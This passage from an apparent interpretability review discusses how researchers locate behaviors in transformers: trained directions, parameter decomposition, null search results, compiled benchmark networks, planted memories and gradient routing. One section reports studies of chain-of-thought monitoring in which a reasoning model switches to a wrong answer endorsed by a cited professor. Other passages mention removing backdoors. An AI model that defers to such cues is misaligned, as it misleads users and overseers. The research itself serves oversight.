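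The MLP result could also mean that the block contains two subspaces that both carry the order of the names but cancel each other out, so that patching one would expose a real signal. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because, by their argument, a similar direction should exist in every MLP block between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. It would be surprising if all these blocks contained a pair of signals that cancel almost exactly.

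### Checks on a trained direction

In the two-coordinate example, every natural activation lies on the horizontal axis, but the patched activation (0, 1) does not. Grant and colleagues found that difference-of-means patching, sparse autoencoders and DAS all produced activations outside the natural range. They consider this harmless if the departure doesn't affect later layers, and a problem if it activates hidden pathways. Whether it is harmless depends on the claim being tested, since a change that doesn't affect the final output can still mislead someone studying the layers in between. They suggest adding a term to the training loss that keeps patched activations close to natural ones.

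That would not remove every false pathway. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with one direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Both directions vary in normal use, but the model doesn't connect them. Patching along a diagonal between them can make it seem that the subject's gender determines the verb's number, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such false features in real models, for both agreement and two-digit addition, using DAS with linear maps slightly more flexible than the usual rotations.

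A simpler check is to compare the direction with the whole activation it belongs to. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, write the approximate effect of patching a unit direction $d$ as

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two runs' activations and $w$ is the gradient of the output measure. For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of patching everything. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, patching everything has an effect of 1. Patching along the line halfway between the two vectors has an effect of 1.207, and patching the direction perpendicular to that line has an effect of −0.207. The larger number doesn't mean that the halfway direction represents the variable better.

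In maps of six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-activation patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Freezing the attention patterns removed more than half of the excess, so many of the directions DAS found seem to work by changing where later heads attend. Training DAS to match the effect of whole-activation patching, instead of to produce the new answer, removed most of the excess. The effect of the untrained difference of means also stayed close to that of whole-activation patching.

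This check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't establish whether the model uses a direction. In the IOI table, the DAS direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than the whole stream, so it would fail the check despite good independent evidence that the model uses it. In the three-unit network, the supposedly illusory direction would pass because it has the same effect as the whole activation.

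### How many dimensions, and how many writers

"The signal is one-dimensional" is a claim about how a layer represents information. It leaves open how many components write the signal and how many read it. Papers often merge these questions, although the answers can differ in both directions. In the two invented networks below, each direction or head contributes an equal share, and the behavior survives the loss of a small share:

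| Network | Ablate one direction | Ablate one head |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, which 12 heads write to | Behavior fails | Behavior survives |
| Ten directions, all written by one head | Behavior survives | Behavior fails |

The order of the names in the IOI task is close to the case in the first row. Wu and colleagues trained a single direction at each of several points in GPT-2 small, at the last token. Interchange accuracy was about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, about 70% in the stream leaving it, and 48% for the combined output of the layer's attention heads. When they trained a direction on each of the layer's 12 heads separately, accuracy was 0% for each. The two most important heads, L8H6 and L8H10, reached less than 20% together. Wu and colleagues conclude that all the heads are crucial.

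The zeros are weaker evidence for this than they look, because interchange accuracy counts only flipped answers. A single head might flip no answers whether four heads each supplied a quarter of the signal or twelve each supplied a twelfth. Wang and colleagues identified only four S-Inhibition heads, two of them in layer 8, and Makelov and colleagues confirmed that these heads write to the direction in the residual stream. Several heads therefore seem to write to one dimension, but how many is still uncertain. Measuring how much each head adds along the direction, and how far the logit difference falls without that contribution, would give a better estimate.

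Several attention heads also read the DAS direction. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the attention of the three Name Mover heads from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is independent evidence that the model uses the DAS direction, since the calculation doesn't involve training a patch to change the answer.

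*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal involves more than one direction, so a single direction isn't always enough to describe a behavior.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Directions describe what a network represents at some point in a run. To describe the computation itself, one can divide up the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

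$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. A piece measures the incoming activation along $v_c$ and adds the vector $u_c$, scaled by that measurement, to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A second network estimates each piece's causal importance $g_c$, between 0 and 1, at each token. A value of 0 means that one can remove the piece there, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. To enforce this, training replaces $W$ with

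$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1,$$

and penalizes any change in the model's predictions. Pieces with an importance of 1 stay in full, while the others can take any permitted strength. (The remainder counts as unimportant everywhere.) Some of the strengths $m_c$ are random. An adversary chooses others by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces low and discourage pieces that are important too often.

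The unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination because the effects of different pieces can cancel out. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so if we only tested removing them together, we would conclude that both are unimportant, even though removing either alone changes the output.

A more extreme example is a decomposition with a separate piece for every training input, where each piece reproduces only the model's answer to that input. This decomposition is just a lookup table, but it passes perfectly if the test always removes all the other pieces together. It fails if the test can leave some of them in, because they interfere with the answer.

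The requirement means that any set of pieces containing the important ones is sufficient. The definitions of $s$ and $b$ relied on a similar assumption, which attention heads violate. Bushnaq and colleagues try to find units that satisfy it.

Causal importance still doesn't detect redundancy. If either of two pieces is enough for a behavior, the training loss can be low when only one of them counts as important, because every set that contains that piece produces the behavior. The number of important pieces therefore gives an upper bound on $s$ but no information about $b$.

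### Previous-token attention across several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model that has four layers of six attention heads each. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were in use. On average, 205 were important at each token position. When they varied the number of allowed pieces over an eightfold range, the number in use (by a slightly different criterion) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas dictionaries that split features would have kept growing.

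A piece of a query or key matrix covers all six heads of a layer, but it could in principle have all its weight in one head. In layer 1, every query and key piece had weight in more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this only weak evidence that the computation spans several heads, because a large weight may have no effect.

They therefore looked at one behavior in detail. Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In this model it is L1H1, which puts about 60% of its attention there, but other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token a good deal. Two pieces stood out, query piece 316 and key piece 329. They have the largest weights among the layer's query and key pieces, and they are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. The contribution of this pair to the attention score in head $h$, for a key $\tau$ tokens back,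 is proportional to

$$(u^h_{316})^\top R_\tau\, u^h_{329},$$

where $u^h$ is the part of a piece's output vector that belongs to head $h$ and $R_\tau$ is the rotation the model uses to encode distance. The contribution was largest at short distances in several heads.

Ablating query piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. So the smallest set that must be ablated to break this attention pattern is one piece or several heads. Someone who ablated one head at a time would probably have concluded that the behavior was distributed, which is also correct when the unit is a head.

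Some of this compactness comes from the method. Each piece has a single input vector $v_c$ but a separate output vector for each head, and it counts as one piece in training whether it covers one head or six. A query piece that spans six heads therefore shows that the heads read the same direction of the residual stream, but not that they work as one mechanism. When a piece is important on nearly every token, the shared direction might carry little more than a constant signal while the rotation supplies the information about distance.

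Ablating query piece 316 also affects more than previous-token attention, because 316 combines with key piece 119 to direct attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks. The pair of 316 and key piece 329 is a better candidate for a specific mechanism than 316 alone, but it explains only where the heads attend. The heads probably move different information, since the subspaces they copy from overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, and in some cases less.

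Query piece 308, which helps detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", is more localized. Most of its weight is in L1H3 and L1H5, and very little is in the other four heads.

### Limits on the choice of unit

If researchers can choose any unit, they can make almost any behavior count as localized. For example, apart from the final normalization, one direction in the last residual state completely determines the difference between two tokens' logits. This is as true of a random network as of a trained one, so it is uninformative to say that the behavior is in one direction.

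When units can be defined more flexibly, a good match between an algorithm and a network is weaker evidence that the network uses that algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions and with no limit on how a network may encode information, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network. In its experiments, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect even in randomly initialized networks, including on the IOI task. The fitted maps between network and algorithm also worked on new data, so testing on held-out prompts doesn't solve the problem. The paper suggests using only linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing accuracy against the map's complexity.

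Makelov and colleagues would also keep components separate, because attention heads and MLP blocks usually do different jobs. In their three-unit network, rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction take the role of unit 3. A similar change in a transformer would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues let a piece span more than one attention head but keep it within a single weight matrix.

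Description length offers a more general constraint. At a crude four bits per number, writing down one direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream takes about 3,000 bits. Listing which 26 of the 144 heads belong to the IOI circuit takes about 95. A direction fitted to a single behavior is therefore a much longer explanation than a list of 26 heads. But if many behaviors share a fixed list of 10,000 pieces, naming one piece takes about 13 bits, and the bits needed to define the list are spread over all the behaviors it explains. A claim of localization is therefore much stronger if the researchers fixed the units before choosing the behavior.

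Bushnaq and colleagues use the number and rank of the important pieces as a stand-in for description length. They acknowledge that a short description of the weights isn't the same as a short description of the computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a piece is.

The units also have to reproduce the model's behavior. When the model was run with only the pieces that had an importance above zero, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had first reached after about 12% of its training compute. The pieces may therefore miss or distort some mechanisms, so small counts of pieces need the same caution as small counts of dictionary latents with a large reconstruction error.

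Robustness to adversarial ablation is the hardest of these constraints to set. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces to ablate, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 (identical predictions would give 0). After 320 steps it was 40, so ablating some of these pieces together does serious damage. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from pieces that play no real part in the behavior. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that people might realistically perform. Someone who wants to switch off a behavior by removing a few pieces would then need to test those removals, separately and together, on the inputs they care about.

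## Searches that find no location, and networks with a known answer

The more often a search method misses existing locations, the weaker its failure to find one is as evidence that a behavior is distributed.

Suppose a search reports a location in 5% of networks where the behavior is distributed and in 20% of networks where it is localized, so its power is 20%. The probability of finding nothing is then 0.95 if the behavior is distributed and 0.80 if it is localized, so finding nothing favors "distributed" by a ratio of only 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.2. With 95% power, the ratio would be 0.95/0.05 = 19. Seven independent searches with 20% power that all find nothing raise the ratio to only about 3.3, and searches that share a blind spot are not independent, so repeating them helps even less.

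A search can miss a location for at least four reasons:

- **Too little power.** The effect may be small compared with the variation between prompts, so noise decides which units rank highest.
- **The wrong unit.** A search through single neurons will miss a direction that is spread evenly over 100 of them.
- **A poor choice of corrupted prompt.** Swapping the names in the IOI prompts, for example, mostly hid the heads that detect repetition.
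- **Redundancy.** Removing one unit at a time misses duplicates, and there may be just two small copies, not a widely spread behavior.

### Seven searches for the effect of an authority

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model 398 multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with and without an opening sentence reporting that a professor endorsed a wrong option. On 48 questions, adding this sentence changed the model's answer from the correct option to the professor's.

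To locate the effect, they copied activations from the run without the professor into the run with the professor and measured

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}},$$

where $m$ is the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the endorsed one. They limited $R$ to values between 0 and 1. In seven tests, they compared the average $R$ on questions where the answer had switched with the average on control questions where it hadn't.

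Only one test gave a positive difference, a scan of six layers and the last 24 token positions on 33 switched questions and 33 controls. But Li and colleagues chose the best sites using the same questions they used to score them. The difference was negative both when they patched the selected sites together and when they tested sites on held-out questions. They describe the behavior as "monitorable but not compactly localized under the tested methods". "Monitorable" means that another model could tell which answers had switched, although looking at the final answer worked equally well. They suggest that the effect may be distributed and dependent on context, or that their methods may be too limited to find it.

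That caution is justified, partly because $R$ can hide a real location. Suppose the professor lowers the margin $m$ from 3 to −2 on a switched question, and from 3 to 2.8 on a control. A patch that raises the margin by 2 on the switched question and by 0.2 on the control gives $R = 0.4$ and $R = 1$ respectively. The difference is −0.6, even though the patch had ten times as much effect on the switched question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the denominator and the limits on $R$ make the negative results hard to interpret.

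The direction of patching also determines what the experiment tests. Copying activations from the clean run, which contains no professor, removes the professor's influence at one site and so tests whether the effect depends on that site. If the influence reaches the answer by two routes, each sufficient, no single patch will remove the effect. Patching the highest-scoring sites together might also fail, because redundant sites score poorly when patched one at a time and may be left out. Copying activations the other way, from the run with the professor into the clean run, would test whether one site is enough to make the model switch. The published result is therefore more informative about $b$ than about $s$.

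The scan may also have started too late. It covered the end of an input that already included the model's written reasoning, and 73% of the traces in a selected subset mentioned the professor. By that point the model could read the professor's influence from its own text, at many positions at once.

### Checking that the search could have succeeded

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets a minimum standard, or power gate, that a measurement must meet before anyone interprets it. The experiment used a similar sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their answers, and the experiment tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's opinion.

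In Qwen3-1.7B, Eftekharizadeh ranked components by their effect on the explanation and compared the top 24 with matched random ones. On one set of questions, the top 24 recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect. If the ratio had been close to 1, this could have meant that the effect was diffuse, or that the measurement was too noisy to rank the components. The gate therefore had two conditions, fixed in advance and tested on separate questions:

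| Condition | Required | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect divided by its standard deviation | at least 2 | 0.57 |
| Effect recovered by the top components divided by that of random ones | at least 2 | 1.85 |

The first ratio was far below the threshold, and the second narrowly missed it. Eftekharizadeh concludes that use of the expert's opinion is "not established", which is different from showing that the explanation doesn't use it. For the same reason, the failed gate is not evidence that the effect is distributed.

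The positive control, a case where the method should succeed, was the computation of the answer itself, with a more explicit cue. The same procedure found 24 of 476 components that recovered 91% of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as 24 random components. So the method can find concentration when the effect is large. But the ratio implies that the random components recovered about 32% of the effect, which is a lot for 5% of the components.

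Even this success depended on the measure. When Eftekharizadeh rescored the answer run by adding up changes over the whole sequence instead of measuring them at one position, the ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. An arbitrary component could therefore be mistaken for the location of the behavior, and a researcher who noticed this might wrongly conclude that the behavior was spread throughout the network.

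It also helps to state how large an effect a null result rules out. Quirke fitted a direction that separates addition from subtraction inside expressions such as (a + b) × c, then added it to Qwen's residual stream while the model wrote its answer. In 32 trials pushing toward addition and 32 pushing toward subtraction, the model never switched to the other operation's answer. For each set of trials, the 95% confidence interval for the switch rate extended up to 10.9%, below the 30% that Quirke had set as a reference. This is evidence against a large effect of that direction at that layer, although pushing toward one of the two operations hardly changed the output. The result doesn't rule out effects of other directions, other layers or states that several components share.

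Positive controls taken from ordinary models also can't independently check the attribution method. We know from behavior that the expert's opinion affects the answer, but our only evidence that a few components carry the effect comes from the method itself. An independent check needs a network in which we know, without running the method, whether the behavior is localized or distributed.

### Compiled programs and InterpBench

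Researchers can get a network with a known answer by constructing its weights instead of training them. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small language of transformer-like operations, into transformer weights. The compiler determines which attention heads and MLP blocks carry out each step, so the circuit is known in advance.

Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, note that most of their weights and activations are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. They therefore used compiled networks as templates and trained new transformers to follow the same circuits, with three losses:

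1. The network has to give the right output on ordinary inputs.
2. When the trainer replaces a circuit component's activation with its value on another input, the output has to match the compiled network's output after the same replacement.
3. When the trainer does this to a component outside the circuit, the output has to stay the same.

The third loss is new in this paper. Without it, a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one component might compute part of the answer in two others, even if the network is perfectly accurate and the intended component passes its own test. With it, the other components can still contribute a constant.

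The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on the first 16. ACDC clearly did better than a method that trains a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). This difference had been much less clear in earlier comparisons. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while EAP, which uses the gradient at a single point, did poorly.

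These scores are evidence that a method can find a small circuit in a network that has one, but not that it would recognize a distributed behavior. The second loss also discourages redundancy, because if a spare copy of a circuit component still held the old value, the output wouldn't match the replacement as the loss requires. A method that can't detect spare copies could therefore score very well.

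Later benchmarks have kept the same emphasis. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes 84 such circuits with 163 labeled components, about two per circuit. AI agents receive the location of each component and have to explain what it does, so the benchmark doesn't test localization. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports applying the same training to 30 more programs, of which only 8 passed a reconstruction check. It also notes that no established method produces unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers.

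Compiled networks are also easier because their components often interact little or not at all. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and the rest of the network in all 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs, because each variable has its own subspace and the effects are additive. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

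The 99 programs show no gap between noising and denoising, so a method that works on them may not work on GPT-2 small, where the gap was large for several heads in the IOI circuit. The measurement covers only the compiled programs, not the transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained from them. Parts of the trained transformers may interact more, but training the models to match the compiled outputs after each replacement gives some reason to expect similar behavior.

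### Text planted in chosen weights

A second approach starts from an ordinary language model and adds something at a known place. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, took 156 sentences defining things that had become well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of the model, picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons across all layers, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They then used five methods to search for the neurons and measured each method's recall, the share of the chosen neurons that it found.

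The table compares two of the methods. One ablates neurons one at a time, and the other trains a mask over all the neurons together to find a small set that still reproduces the sentence. Each method could select as many neurons as had been trained, so random guessing would find 0.1% or 1% of the trained neurons.

| Model and share of neurons trained | Neurons to find (approx.) | Ablating one at a time | Trained mask |
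|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 0.1% | 37 | 54.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-2 small, 1% | 369 | 24.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 0.1% | 307 | 14.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1% | 3,072 | 4.1% | 29.7% |

The two methods did about equally well when the memory was in 37 neurons. When it was in 1% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, ablating neurons one at a time missed 96% of the ones that held it. This directly measures how often a search fails when there is something to find. It also suggests that the search gets worse as a memory spreads over more neurons, each with a smaller effect.

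Recall probably understates how well the methods did. Chang and colleagues know which weights they trained, but not how much the memory depends on each one. If the memory depended mostly on 100 of the 369 neurons, a method that found exactly those 100 would have a recall of only 27%. Removing the trained neurons in different combinations would give estimates of $s$ and $b$ for the planted sentence, which would provide a better standard for scoring the methods.

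Chang and colleagues also tested text that the models had memorized during ordinary training, where nobody knows which neurons store it. They removed the neurons that each method chose and checked whether the model forgot the target text and still remembered the others. The five methods ranked in the same order as on the planted sentences, which is some evidence that the planted test is relevant to ordinary memorization. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing the 0.5% of neurons that the mask selected made the model forget 57.7% of the target's tokens on average. But every method had trouble erasing one text without damaging the model's memory of others, so the neurons weren't specific to a single text.

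*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* extended this work to methods for removing memorized noise and backdoors from small models. It reports that most earlier methods, including those of Chang and colleagues, traded speed against effectiveness, and that a new method, Balanced Subnet, did better.

### Training that confines a behavior

Planting a sentence after training is artificial. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which confines a behavior to chosen parts of the network while the model is learning it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the method as masking parts of the computation so that training on certain data updates only certain parameters. Researchers can then delete those parameters to remove what the model learned from that data.

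*Beyond Data Filtering* tests this by training models on Wikipedia and removing their knowledge of biology. It reports that the original version of gradient routing balanced forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge about as well as a weak filter on the training data did, but used more computation. The paper's own variant, SGTM, balanced the two better.

Two later projects apply the idea in other settings. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds small modules to a shared core and uses labels on the data to decide which module each example trains. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses two removable add-ons during reinforcement learning. When a detector flags unintended behavior, training leaves the first add-on unchanged and doubles the update to the second, which developers can later switch off.

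If the training works as intended, the chosen parameters are a known breaking set for the behavior. They aren't a sufficient set, because they still rely on everything the core has learned. The behavior may also exist elsewhere. For instance, the first add-on can learn it from examples that the detector misses. Researchers therefore need to delete the chosen parameters and measure what remains before using such a model as a standard. These projects aim to remove behaviors, but their models would also be well suited to grading search methods.

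In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models to find the circuit for each task. Sparsity makes small circuits more likely, but it doesn't determine where they are. The researchers still had to search for each circuit, with no known answer to check the result against.

### The missing comparison

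Nearly all these networks were designed to contain a localized behavior. To find out what a failed search means, we also need networks that do the same task but in which the behavior is jointly distributed or redundantly distributed, and we need to score each method on how well it tells the three kinds apart.

The closest existing test seems to be by Chen and colleagues, who sorted connections into AND, OR and ADDER. They hand-built a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, each of which outputs a constant. If $x$ is the sum of the two outputs, a final step of ReLU(x − 1) makes an AND network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) makes an OR network and ReLU(x) makes an ADDER. They then ran ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning (which trains a mask over connections) with noising and with denoising. The first three rows of the table show how many of the two heads each method found. The last row adds a network that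 uses only one head, which was not part of their design, and its results are predicted from the same logic.

| Network | ACDC or EdgePruning, noising | EAP, noising | ACDC or EdgePruning, denoising | EAP, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ADDER | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One head only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With noising, ACDC returns one head for each of the OR and localized networks, so it can't distinguish them. With denoising, it can't distinguish the AND network from the localized one. Running ACDC both ways identifies all four networks. EAP with noising finds nothing in the OR network, which someone could mistake for a sign of many small contributions.

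Two heads are too few to represent a behavior that needs many parts, and the networks have no real task, since their input is always zero. A fuller test could adapt the losses from InterpBench. The experimenter could train a localized network so that its output follows a replacement in any one of two or three chosen units. A redundant network's output would stay the same after a replacement in one copy and change after replacements in all of them. A jointly distributed network would fail when any one of many units loses its value. All three networks would need the same architecture and task, and about the same accuracy. With 20 units, there are about a million subsets to ablate, so the experimenter could check $s$ and $b$ directly instead of assuming the training worked.

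Some existing designs offer part of this range. Chang and colleagues could vary how many neurons hold a sentence. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a setting that lets data meant for one module also update the core, which improves the ability but makes it less modular. Raising that setting in steps would produce a series of models in which the same ability is less and less confined to its module.

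Researchers would then run each method without being told which network they had, and record the result as "localized", "jointly distributed", "redundantly distributed" or "nothing found". The fraction of localized networks in which a method found nothing, and the same fraction for distributed networks, are the two probabilities needed for the ratio at the start of this section. Running the seven authority tests on these networks would provide an estimate of how much weight to give their failure.

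The networks should also have interactions about as strong as those in trained language models. Otherwise a method might distinguish the three arrangements in the test but confuse them in GPT-2.
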